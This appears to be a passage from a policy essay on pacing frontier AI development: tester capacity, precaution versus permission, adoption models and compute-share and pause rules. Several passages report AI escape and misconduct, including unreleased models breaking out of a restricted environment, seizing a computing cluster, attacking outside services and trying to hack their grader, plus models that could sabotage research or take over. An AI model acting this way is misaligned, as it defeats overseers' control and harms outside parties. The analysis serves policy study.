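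The General Accounting Office found that 3.1% of the new drugs approved in the eight years before the fees were later withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with 3.5% in the eight years after. With so few withdrawals, the difference could easily be due to chance, and it changes with the years chosen.

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that the FDA approved an unusual number of drugs in the two months before a review deadline, and that those drugs were more likely than others to be withdrawn later or to need a new safety warning. FDA staff disputed some of the data, but a later study by Carpenter and other colleagues also linked approvals just before a deadline to more safety problems. Drugs that take until the deadline may be harder to judge, so the pattern does not prove that reviewers rushed. It does suggest that hiring more reviewers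 is a safer way to speed up reviews than only giving the existing ones less time.

### When an AI tester runs late

In both drug review and AI testing, a product may have to wait because nobody is free to examine it, but the size of the gain from drug fees doesn't carry over to AI. A drug review checks a large body of evidence from years of clinical trials, while testers of frontier models often have to invent the tests as they go. A new drug may also treat people who have no alternative, whereas older AI models keep working during a delay.

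The effect of a shortage of testers depends on the law. Under the rules that Amodei supports, a company may not release a model until it passes testing, so a shortage delays release. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed that CAISI be required to evaluate the most capable models before release but have no power to block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, objects that such a regime "binds least when capacity is thinnest". A shortage of testers would then reduce safety instead of delaying release.

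Suppose companies submit a new model every four weeks and the only team of testers needs six weeks for each. Every model would then wait two weeks longer for testing than the one before it.

| Situation | Wait before testing starts, after one year | Models released untested |
|---|---|---|
| One team, and no release before testing | About six months | None |
| One team, and release after a missed deadline | Short | At least a third |
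| Two teams, under either rule | None | None |

A second team of ten people would cost about $3.5 million a year at IFP's rate. If holding back one model for a month costs its users $100 million, preventing about one day of delay a year would cover the team's cost. Companies often release models at about the same time, so even two teams would sometimes have a queue. Some spare capacity is worth paying for, even though idle testers look wasteful in a budget.

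Frontier companies could pay for this themselves, as drug companies do. Khan counts roughly five in the United States, so splitting the $84 million a year that IFP recommends for CAISI equally would cost each company about $17 million. But a tester might become reluctant to annoy the companies that fund it, as critics have said of the FDA. Congress could reduce that risk by fixing the fees in law, so that a company pays the same whatever the tester finds.

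Money won't remove every delay, because testing bodies also struggle to hire experts, and Khan points out that nobody has an accepted way to measure some of the gravest dangers, such as loss of control. Research on medical devices suggests that this lack of accepted measures would slow testing too. Ariel Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first company to seek American approval for a new type of device waited about seven months longer than the companies that followed it. The novelty of the technology explained little of the difference, and waits became shorter once the FDA published clear guidelines. Frontier models are often the first of their kind, so developing and publishing test methods early could save time and improve the tests.

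In 2021, Renda and colleagues warned that bodies qualified to certify AI systems were in extremely short supply. Four years later, the European Commission proposed postponing the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems, citing missing technical standards and delays in appointing authorities and assessment bodies. It said these delays could significantly raise compliance costs and slow innovation.

A law also has to specify what happens when testers miss a deadline despite good funding. Khan suggests a limited extension instead of automatic release. If the extension were four weeks, a company would know its maximum wait, and testers could finish examining a model that worried them. The FDA's experience with deadlines is a reason to let testers use that time without justifying every extra day. But if every evaluation needed the extension, it would only delay each release by a month, and hiring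 more testers would be a better remedy.

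## Deciding before the evidence is in

Even with enough testers, governments often have to decide about AI before they have good evidence. Bengio and colleagues describe this as an evidence dilemma, because governments may act too early and restrict something harmless, or act too late to reverse the harm. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) give the example of chatbots in secondary schools, which teachers may be unable to remove even after it becomes clear that students learn less.

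It can be hard to tell even afterwards whether a government chose well. In March 2023, an open letter asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and no pause followed. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) says the request now looks premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. That may be right, but a good outcome doesn't show that the risk was small, since a gamble with a 10% chance of disaster still ends well 90% of the time.

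### Precaution or permission

A government that lacks good evidence about whether a technology is dangerous can choose between two opposite defaults. It can follow the precautionary principle and restrict the technology until it knows more, or follow permissionless innovation and allow the technology until someone shows that it does harm.

The precautionary principle comes from environmental policy and has several versions. The legal scholar Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, quotes a mild one from the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The strong version puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity, so an AI company would have to show that its model is safe.

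The best argument for the strong version of the precautionary principle is that it makes companies look for dangers before anyone gets hurt, as Sachs points out in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*. AI companies know more about their models than any regulator does, so it makes sense for them to do much of this work.

Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle "leads in no direction at all". Restricting a technology creates risks too, so a government that had to avoid every unproven risk could neither act nor refrain from acting. For example, restricting a model because it might help a terrorist make a virus might also prevent a laboratory from using it to make the vaccine. He thinks people overlook this partly because losing something bothers them more than missing out on an equal gain.

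Sachs replies that the strong version does not demand zero risk and allows trade-offs. But there is no accepted way to measure loss of control in frontier AI, so no company could prove its model safe in this respect, and the strong version would amount to a ban of unknown length.

The EU uses a version of the precautionary principle that weighs the costs of regulating against the costs of not regulating. This avoids Sunstein's objection, but it requires estimates of probability, which governments lack. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue that states already have a duty under international law to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, even without scientific certainty. A government that accepted this duty would still need those estimates to decide how much to restrict.

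In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) favours extra caution when a harm would be irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is. He recommends that they spend money or accept delay now to keep the option of preventing the harm later, when they know more. The benefit of keeping that option open is called option value.

Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, gives three reasons for taking special precautions against catastrophes. People sometimes give too little weight to a small chance of an enormous loss. Politicians put off measures that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future. And for some dangers, nobody can assign a probability.

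*Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, which mentions AI as a possible case, warns that when probabilities are unknown, choosing the policy with the least bad worst outcome can be a mistake if that policy costs a great deal, gives up possible "miracles" or creates new risks. Winter and Bullock (2026) make a similar point in *Radical Optionality* about treating extinction as an infinite loss that outweighs any finite benefit. AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so the possible gain could be just as large, and the comparison still depends on the probabilities.

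The libertarian writer Adam Thierer defends permissionless innovation. As Winter and Bullock describe his position, the government would enforce existing laws and help industry agree on voluntary standards. The best argument for it comes from history. The US government mostly left the early internet alone, and that decision worked out better than the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a law on home taping that personal computers soon made obsolete. Winter and Bullock add that regulation made nuclear power too expensive to compete, and that hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution as a result.

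The main weakness of permissionless innovation is that many existing laws take effect only after harm has occurred. A court can order a company to pay for damage, but that helps little if the damage exceeds what any company could pay. Existing laws also have gaps. By April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in software. Winter and Bullock think releasing such a model to the public without warning would probably have been legal, even though it could have caused significant harm. They also note that people who want fewer rules for nuclear power stations do not want private citizens to own nuclear weapons. Thierer's default therefore works only if AI never becomes that dangerous, and people disagree about whether it will.

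### A two-year example

Neither default accounts for what a government would learn by waiting. Gans (2024) studies this with a two-period model in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. The example below follows his approach with invented figures.

Suppose a new kind of AI would bring a gain of $100 billion a year if safe and a net loss of $500 billion a year if harmful. A government thinks there is a 15% chance that it is harmful, and looks only two years ahead. In the second year, everyone will use the AI unless harm has come to light. If the AI is harmful, the harm is certain to come to light if the whole economy uses it in the first year, and has a 50% chance of doing so if half the economy does.

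If everyone adopts the AI at once and nobody can give it up later, the expected gain is

0.85 × $200 billion − 0.15 × $1,000 billion = $20 billion

If the government makes everyone wait a year, while laboratories run tests that would detect the harm half the time, the expected gain is

0.85 × $100 billion − 0.15 × 0.5 × $500 billion = $47.5 billion

| First year | Expected gain if people can give up the AI | Expected gain if adoption is permanent |
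|---|---|---|
| Everyone adopts | $95 billion | $20 billion |
| Half the economy adopts | $52.5 billion | $34 billion |
| Nobody adopts, and tests would detect harm half the time | $47.5 billion | $47.5 billion |
| Nobody adopts, and nobody learns anything | $10 billion | $10 billion |

Waiting is the best choice only if adoption is permanent and the government uses the time to learn. The option value is the $37.5 billion that the tests add to the value of waiting. Waiting without learning anything is the worst choice in both columns.

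When adoption is permanent, waiting for tests is better than adopting everywhere at once if

p × q × L > (1 − p) × B − p × L

Here p is the chance that the AI is harmful, q the chance that tests would detect the harm, L the yearly loss from a harmful AI and B the yearly gain from a safe one. The left side is the expected loss that the tests would prevent, and the right side is the expected first-year gain lost by waiting.

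If the chance of harm is 15%, waiting is worthwhile if the tests would detect harm more than about 13% of the time. If the chance is 10%, the tests would have to detect harm more than 80% of the time. At 5%, even perfect tests would not justify the wait. Experts' estimates of AI risk differ by far more than five percentage points, so two reasonable governments could easily reach opposite decisions.

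Looking only two years ahead exaggerates the loss from waiting, because the year of delay is half of that time. If people would keep using the AI for ten years after the first, the tests would need to detect harm only 8% of the time at a 10% risk. But if people can stop using the AI, adopting it at once is still better than waiting, even for perfect tests, because a year of use would reveal the same harm and the expected gain in that year is positive.

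### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger simply as time passes. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster that damages every sector using it, and some of those sectors cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. The best policy is to let the sectors with the least potential for damage adopt first and to add others as confidence grows.

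They illustrate this with a disaster that has a 20% chance of ever happening and, if it does, would take 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one will still happen falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. They assume the damage is one to five times what a sector produces, and that half the sectors cannot switch back to the old technology. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points.

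Acemoglu and Lensman argue that a better technology should spread more slowly, but only when a disaster would do more damage than the technology produces. A more powerful technology does more damage in a disaster, and a short delay matters less when the technology will bring large benefits for a long time afterwards. When the damage would be smaller than what the technology produces, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

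The long delays also depend on slow learning. If the disaster took an average of five years to arrive instead of 20, the same equations would give full adoption after about 21 and 25 years. The example assumes that the new technology is no better than the old one at the start, so adopting it early would bring almost no benefit. That isn't true of AI, which is already useful in many jobs.

Companies in this model adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. Disinformation made with AI, for example, could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. A different tax for each sector would correct this, but a government would need to know in detail what damage the technology could do in each one. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a simpler rule that lets low-risk sectors adopt freely and keeps the technology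 out of the most dangerous ones until a set date. They see a similar idea in the EU's stricter rules for high-risk uses of AI.

Gans questions the assumption that people will learn about a technology's harms just by waiting. A new social media algorithm, for example, may look harmless in a short trial but change how people behave once millions of them use it. If a harm can be discovered only through real use, nobody learns about it by waiting. According to a summary of his paper, Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, the precautionary argument is then "turned on its head".

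In Gans's model, learning by use favours faster adoption if people can undo it. If they can't, the effect depends on what the government would otherwise have done. A government that would have allowed the AI everywhere should hold back somewhat, while one that would have refused it may do better to allow a limited trial. In the two-year example, the AI does more harm than good on average once the chance of harm passes about 17%, but a trial in part of the economy is still worthwhile up to about 19%, even if the adopters can never stop using it.

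Gans's argument is convincing for harms such as cheating in schools or the loss of certain jobs, which appear gradually and leave time to respond. It fails for extinction, because nobody would survive to learn from it. Researchers can, however, learn about loss of control from smaller failures. In July 2026, for example, several copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a restricted environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, according to IFP. But nobody knows whether such a warning will always come before a catastrophe.

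A limited trial can combine both ways of learning. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator first decide whether a system may go on sale at once or must begin with a controlled trial. After the trial, the regulator either allows the release or withdraws the system. They find that a tax on harm would work less well because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe their beliefs.

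### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

Koh and Sanguanmoo include both learning by waiting and learning by use in one model. A company decides how far to scale up a technology and cannot scale it back later. The company knows at least as much as the regulator and is more eager to go ahead because it bears only part of the harm or receives an unusually large share of the gains. The regulator caps how far the company may have scaled up by each date and changes the cap as evidence arrives.

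The regulator sets the cap by working out how fast it would scale up the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information. With that cap, society does at least as well on average as if the regulator had been in charge, whatever the company privately knows. A company with no extra information will usually go up to the cap, as the regulator would have done. A company that stops earlier has probably learned something worrying or expects to learn more soon. News bad enough to slow a company that is keen to go ahead would have slowed the regulator too.

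In the two-year example with permanent adoption, a company that ignored the harm would spread the AI across the whole economy immediately, and society's expected gain would be $20 billion. If the government capped adoption at half the economy and lifted the cap after a year without harm, the expected gain would be $34 billion.

Koh and Sanguanmoo show that this kind of cap gives the best worst-case result. Of the rules that do so, it is the only one the regulator would never have a reason to replace later. Their earlier work, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), combined a fixed tax on risky research with a hard quota on experiments.

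The guarantee depends on the regulator's estimate of the risk, which determines the cap. If that estimate is badly wrong, the cap will be too. The cap also doesn't help when a company is more cautious than society would like. And the regulator has to measure how far the technology has gone and revise the cap quickly, which legislatures rarely manage. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the cap should be, who should set it and how to enforce it.

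### Measures that do not slow AI

A government can also learn about AI without restricting it. In *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (Center for Data Innovation, September 2026), Daniel Castro supports more spending on security, testing, monitoring and safety research but argues against a slowdown. He points out that nobody has the data to calculate the probability of extinction. To cause extinction, an AI would have to become far more capable, develop goals that conflict with human interests, gain access to resources, avoid detection and overcome every remaining obstacle. Castro sees little evidence that all of this will happen.

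Castro's best argument is that more capable models could help researchers find security flaws and test safeguards, so holding AI back would also hold back some of the tools for making it safe. His point about missing data is weaker, because it counts equally against a confident claim that the risk is low. He also mentions earlier fears that came to nothing, such as a particle collider creating a black hole that swallowed the planet, but nobody would survive to record a prediction of extinction that came true.

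Winter and Bullock would give governments new powers as well as more knowledge. They call their strategy "radical optionality", and it rests on four assumptions:

- AI that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did could arrive within ten years.
- Nobody knows what it will be able to do, or how best to manage its risks and benefits.
- A technology with such important military uses will eventually need some government oversight.
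- Governments need years to build the institutions for that oversight.

Some argue that governments should avoid heavy rules for now and prepare to regulate well later. Companies would report safety information to the government, and the law would protect employees who reveal serious dangers. Governments would test models, hire more experts and help companies protect their models from theft.

Winter and Bullock also want regulators, rather than legislators, to define which models a law covers. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built from one whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. The legislature would have had to pass a new law to change the limit, but an agency could have updated it much more quickly.

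IFP made 23 recommendations in August 2026 for the risks of AI that does AI research by itself. It looked for measures that would cost little or bring clear benefits even if those risks turned out to be small. Three of them fit Winter and Bullock's strategy well:

- Congress should require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of this research and to report serious incidents. IFP says that the transparency laws in California and New York would not have obliged OpenAI to disclose its July incident.
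- CAISI should place staff inside the leading companies and have a direct line to a senior official in the White House or the cabinet.
- CAISI should write guidelines in advance for a period of very rapid AI progress, including the level of risk at which companies should change course.

### How much preparation is worth

Winter and Bullock would let governments spend "an almost unlimited amount of money" on preparation, because they regard lost innovation as the only serious downside. They argue that even a 5% chance of helping would justify a measure's cost "a thousand times over".

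That can be true of a small programme. On the earlier break-even figures, which count only American lives, a $1 billion programme with a 5% chance of working breaks even if success would lower the risk of extinction by 0.0006 percentage points, and repays its cost a thousand times if success would lower it by about 0.6 points. A programme costing 1% of American GDP, with the same chance of working, would need a reduction of about 0.18 points to break even. It could not repay its cost a thousand times even if success would prevent an otherwise certain extinction.

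Counting other countries' lives or AI's benefits would raise these limits but not remove them. The limits matter little for the measures Winter and Bullock propose, because most of those measures are cheap.

### Whether the burden on companies is small

The Biden administration proposed a rule requiring developers of the most advanced models to report their safety test results and security measures to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Winter and Bullock say about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. That understates the work, because someone has to collect the results and check the report, but the expense would still be minor for a frontier developer. OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to the rule but did not object to the basic idea.

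Other costs could be larger. A leak from a government office could expose trade secrets, as could a rule that made companies publish too much. Winter and Bullock want independent audits once reporting works well, though they admit audits are a heavier burden. A regulator that can quickly update the definition of a frontier model can also quickly extend it to smaller companies, for which the same paperwork would be a serious expense. Winter and Bullock think the California bill's fixed limit was probably meant to reassure start-ups. A law could offer similar reassurance by exempting companies below a certain size and leaving the rest of the definition to the regulator.

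The claim that the burden is negligible also covers only the preparation. Under IFP's guidelines, a company whose research passed a risk threshold might have to move staff and compute to safety work or to products for customers. IFP argues that AI could still improve much faster than it does today. That may be true, but it would improve more slowly than it could without the guidelines, and that delay is also a burden.

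### Whether governments would use new powers well

Officials with new powers may look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock take this objection seriously and rely mainly on elected politicians to supervise the agencies. They also leave wider emergency powers off their list. They believe the US government abused such powers to punish Anthropic for its position in contract negotiations, but they accept that a government might need them in a real emergency.

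Supervision by elected politicians gives little protection when those politicians misuse the powers themselves. Testing and reporting are safer than emergency powers, but a government could still hide an unwelcome test result or use confidential reports to favour one company. CAISI has already stopped publishing its safety evaluations. A duty to publish results, apart from details that would help an attacker, would make such misuse harder.

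Winter and Bullock oppose early rules partly because governments find it hard to change course after choosing an approach. New agencies and reporting duties are also hard to undo, and could survive long after anyone needed them. Congress could set an expiry date for them, so that they would end unless legislators voted to renew them.

Leaving governments weak also has risks, because an unprepared government would probably still act in a crisis, but hastily and with little information. IFP fears that public anger could then lead to crude measures, such as a general ban on new data centres. Such a ban would slow AI research and also stop people from using the same computers for medicine or cyber defence.

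### When preparation is no longer enough

Winter and Bullock describe two developments that would end the period of preparation. If AI stopped improving and no transformative system was in sight, most of their measures would become redundant. If such a system was close and serious dangers were appearing, governments would need to impose real restrictions. They do not say what evidence would show that this point had come.

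A government that waits for unmistakable evidence will probably act too late, because new laws take time to pass. Winter and Bullock want to start building institutions now for the same reason. According to IFP, the length of software tasks that AI can complete, measured by the time a person would need, doubles about every seven months. Suppose AI becomes dangerous when it can complete tasks that take a person 100 hours. If a new law takes two years, legislators have to start when AI can handle tasks of only about nine hours. If the law already exists and an agency can apply it within two months, the agency can wait until AI can handle tasks of about 82 hours.

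The extra time would let the government gather much better evidence before it restricted anything. A law of this kind needs a threshold that triggers it, such as a test result showing that a model can carry out a dangerous task without human help. IFP wants CAISI to develop these thresholds with companies and outside experts. It does not think present evidence justifies applying them, or that companies should commit to a particular set yet.

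Choosing a trigger is difficult because task length may be a poor guide to danger, and a new model can pass a threshold by a wide margin, as Claude Mythos did in cybersecurity. A trigger therefore has to leave some room for error, which makes false alarms more likely. One solution would be to make the first restrictions short. For example, they could lapse after three months unless an independent review confirmed the danger, so a false alarm would cause at most three months of delay.

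## Rules that trade development time for safety research

Slowing AI development reduces the danger only if somebody uses the extra time to make AI safer. In their July 2026 letter, "Pacing the Frontier", the employees asked for tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted by Lifland and colleagues), but did not ask for a slowdown itself. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, reads the letter as a call to prepare.

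In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice. Opponents can therefore accuse its supporters of wanting things they don't want, and supporters can promise benefits that no actual rule would bring.

### Amodei's argument for buying time

Amodei thinks safety researchers could make good use of a delay now, though they could not have in 2023. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can examine these failures directly. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment, the work of making models pursue the goals their developers intend.

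Two developments persuaded Amodei that the time was needed. First, AI had begun to help build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, which he thought had drastically sped up progress since the summer. Second, in OpenAI's July incident, AI agents attacked outside systems and tried to hack the program that graded them. He fears that a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

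His plan starts with outside evaluators who work inside each company, as supervisors do in some banks, with much the same access as employees. Anthropic has committed to this without waiting for its competitors. Companies in democratic countries would then agree, with their governments' help, to limit the rate of progress, and those governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states.

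Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's own company is winning the race he wants to slow, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. That is a good reason for a government to set the rules, but it doesn't show whether a year or two of safety research would be enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, doubts it because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years, even if AI speeds up the research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is also sceptical that careful work and moderate caution will be enough. Both disagree with Amodei largely about how much a year of research can improve safety.

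### Four rules for slowing a company down

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, proposed four ways for the US government to pace AI development at US companies. They suggest starting with the simplest and moving to better but harder ones.

The simplest rule is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those a company uses only internally. A government could require companies to use their compute only to serve outside customers and leave the rest idle. Inspectors would only have to confirm that no chips were training models or running experiments. A company could still avoid some of the pause's effect by generating training data beforehand, and its staff could keep finding ways to run existing models more efficiently. The rule would also stop any safety research that needs compute, which is one reason to treat it as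 a stopgap.

Alternatively, the government could set minimum compute shares, for example 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave 5% for improving capabilities. Companies would keep earning money from customers. A company could get around this limit by paying an outside firm to generate training data on its models and then buying the data back, or by training new models on its customers' conversations. Companies would have to agree to do neither, and auditors with extensive access would check that the customers were real.

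The share of compute set aside for safety research is harder to enforce, since much research makes models both safer and more capable. Lifland and colleagues would therefore make companies publish the work instead of asking auditors to classify it. A company that used its safety compute to improve capabilities would pay for the work and share the results with its competitors. But a company might keep its most advanced code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing it, which would make the experiments less useful. Lifland and colleagues would start with a share of about 5%, let auditors approve some redactions, and raise the share to 25% once the arrangement seemed to work.

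Their third proposal is to bar companies from using a model for AI research until at least nine months after it finished training. This would delay when a model could sabotage research or make its successor loyal to itself. It would also slow development most when progress is fastest, because a nine-month-old model would then be far behind the newest one. Auditors would have to examine each model's work and decide whether it counted as AI research. If the rule exempted safety work and testing, a company could disguise capability research as either, so Lifland and colleagues would drop the exemptions if companies abused them.

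Finally, the government could cap the risk itself. Several independent assessors would estimate the existential risk from each company's work over a coming period, and the company would have to keep the average estimate below, say, 1% a month. It could slow down, choose a safer design or monitor its models more closely. Companies would try to persuade assessors that their models were safe, and a hostile government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. A cap of 1% a month is also very loose. If three companies each carried that risk every month for 17 months, the chance of a catastrophe would be about 40%. American aviation rules, by comparison, allow a catastrophic failure at most once in a billion flight hours.

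Lifland and colleagues considered the risk cap the best of the four if governments could run it well. By November their group was arguing that it was too early to rely on it. Westover (2026) explains in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows, even in theory, how to show convincingly that a model capable of great harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on personal judgment, under heavy pressure to let development continue.

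In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) prefer a simpler limit. Companies would publish audited figures on their compute use, and from January 2027 they could use no more than 15% of their compute to improve capabilities. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that this would delay a period of explosive AI progress by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent AI from taking over, so they would use it to put a more lasting policy in place.

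### Waiting periods of 14 to 90 days

Amodei proposed a milder version of the nine-month lag in November. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day wait. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had also delayed a training run.

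Lifland estimates that if such measures began in January 2027, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay AI that can do nearly all office work by about 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait applied throughout the same period would delay it by about four weeks. Postponing one training run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue. A wait has more effect because it applies to each new model and stops that model from speeding up work on the next.

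In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day offer almost absurdly small. Even if Anthropic's models took six more generations to reach a critical level of capability, the waits would total only 84 days. Lifland estimates that the real delay would be even shorter, since researchers can work with the previous model in the meantime. The 14-day wait is more useful for testing the rule than for gaining time for safety research.

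### Two promises and one unknown

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a government that wants to promise that the danger will never rise above a fixed ceiling and that no AI capability will arrive more than 12 months late, which is how long a rival country would need to catch up. The government has to choose its rule before it knows how well safety research works.

The model covers the period from when AI can do all software engineering to when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. In the model, AI developers use half their compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers, and their total compute doubles every six months. The catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control over AI.

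The model uses a hazard rate, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner's does, but measures it per month. If the hazard over the whole period adds up to H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a 75% probability corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386. A monthly hazard can be greater than 1. If it stayed at 2, for example, a catastrophe within the month would have a probability of 86%. In the model,

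hazard = (danger of running the current model + danger of advancing to a stronger one) × e^(−S)

S is safety knowledge, meaning everything researchers have learned about making AI safe. It is measured by how much it lowers the hazard. Each additional 0.69 units of S halves the hazard from every later model.

Under slower development, each model runs for more months and the total danger of advancing stays the same, so a delay helps only if S grows enough to offset the extra exposure.

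Gan assumes that safety research at its usual 5% share of compute adds 0.086 units of knowledge a month, enough to remove 8.3% of all later hazard. Half of this learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so extra compute helps less and less. Moving all compute into safety research would multiply its share by 20 but make learning only 2.74 times as fast, about 0.236 units a month.

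### How productive safety research has to be

With these figures, the calculation takes four steps:

1. Without any safety knowledge, running the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, so the hazard is about 57 times too high.
2. Dividing the hazard by 57 takes 4.05 units of safety knowledge, because e^4.05 is about 57.
3. With all compute in safety research, producing that much knowledge takes 4.05 ÷ 0.236, or 17.2 months.
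4. Development may last 30 months, made up of the usual 18 and the permitted delay of 12. Safety research must therefore be at least 17.2 ÷ 30, or 0.57, times as productive as Gan assumes.

If research is less productive than that, no rule can keep both promises. The general formula is

minimum productivity = ln(final hazard ÷ ceiling) ÷ (fastest learning per month × months available)

Because of the logarithm, halving the ceiling would raise the minimum research productivity only from 0.57 to 0.67 times the assumed level. The length of the permitted delay matters more. The minimum would be 0.95 if the government allowed no delay and 0.41 if it allowed two years.

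Reaching 0.57 is necessary but not sufficient, because the calculation assumes that all compute goes to safety research for the full 30 months, leaving none to build the final model.

### Learn, then replay

Gan avoids this problem with a policy called "learn, then replay". For 12 months, the company puts all its compute into safety research and does not advance its capabilities. Its compute quadruples in that time, so it can then repeat the original development path exactly a year late using an eighth of its compute instead of half. An eighth of the larger stock is the same number of chips as half of the original one. The other seven-eighths continues to produce safety knowledge.

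This keeps both promises if research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. At that level, the year of learning adds 1.96 units of knowledge and the replay adds 2.78. The total of 4.74 is higher than the 4.05 in the earlier calculation because that calculation left out the danger of advancing to the final model. Including that danger doubles the hazard at the end, so the company needs enough extra knowledge to halve the hazard once more. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results leave open whether any rule works.

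At 0.69, the policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. The improvement is somewhat larger than this, because the 75% figure depends on research being as productive as Gan supposes.

Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. This understates the sacrifice, since customers, including any hospital that had come to depend on AI, would receive no service for the first 30 months. The percentage is low because compute grows so fast that most of the five-year value comes near the end. At full speed, only about 7% of it would arrive in the first two years.

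The company would also have no customers to pay for its chips, yet in the model its compute keeps doubling every six months. A government might have to pay instead, in which case the policy, whose main drawback was meant to be delay, would also need an enormous public budget.

If research is as productive as Gan assumes, a version with a smaller loss of service is possible. The company stops serving customers for 7.5 months, then gives 39% of its compute to customers, 40% to safety research and 21% to capability research. Customers lose 4.1% of the service value they would have received over five years, but still lose about half of what they would have received in the first two. The chance of catastrophe is again 8%. The full year of learning would lower it to 2% at the same productivity.

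The risk is low because of the knowledge the companies build, not because of the ceiling itself. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling for 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77%, slightly higher than at full speed.

Learning first also depends on early discoveries still applying to later models. If half the safety knowledge lost its value as models improved, "learn, then replay" would need research to be more productive than Gan assumes. A later pause can then be better, particularly if stronger models make research more productive, as Bostrom expects. In one of Gan's examples, the knowledge loses half its value and research becomes three times as productive by the end. A 12-month pause then works best just after month 9, cutting the chance of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points. A pause at the start would cut it by 44.8 points, so the gain from waiting is small even in a case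 that favours it. A late pause also cannot undo an earlier breach of the ceiling.

### What the four proposals do if research disappoints

A risk ceiling makes the length of the delay uncertain, because companies have to wait until they have enough safety knowledge. Under the rule Gan simulates, the delay is 12 months if research is as productive as assumed, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. With rules that fix compute shares, the delay is known in advance, but the risk depends on what the research achieves.

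Each rule in the table is set to use about a year of delay when research works as assumed. That requires a 21-month lag on research models, much longer than the nine months in the original proposal. The last column covers ten versions of the model that make different assumptions about how safety research works, with each rule adjusted to suit them.

| Rule | Change in chance of catastrophe if safety research achieves nothing | Range of changes over ten versions |
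|---|---|---|
| Minimum compute shares | Up 5.4 points | Down 15 to 71 points |
| 12-month pause, with freed compute going to safety | Down 4.7 points if it comes at the start | Down 21 to 68 points |
| Lag on models used for research | Up 16.8 points | Up 12 points to down 36 |
| Risk ceiling | Nobody could keep to it | Up 24 points to down 74 |

When safety research achieves nothing, slowing development usually makes matters worse because people spend longer with dangerous models. The lag does the most harm because it adds much of its delay near the end of development, when the models are most dangerous.

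An early pause is an exception because the first models in the scenario are fairly safe, and the compute that accumulates during the pause lets the company get through the later, dangerous stages faster. This stops working if the pause starts after about month 13. It could also fail if rapid progress is more dangerous than assumed, which is the usual objection to letting unused compute build up.

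The results support moving compute into safety research early. They support the risk ceiling less clearly, because it produces either the largest improvement or the largest increase in risk, depending on the version.

### If the starting risk is lower

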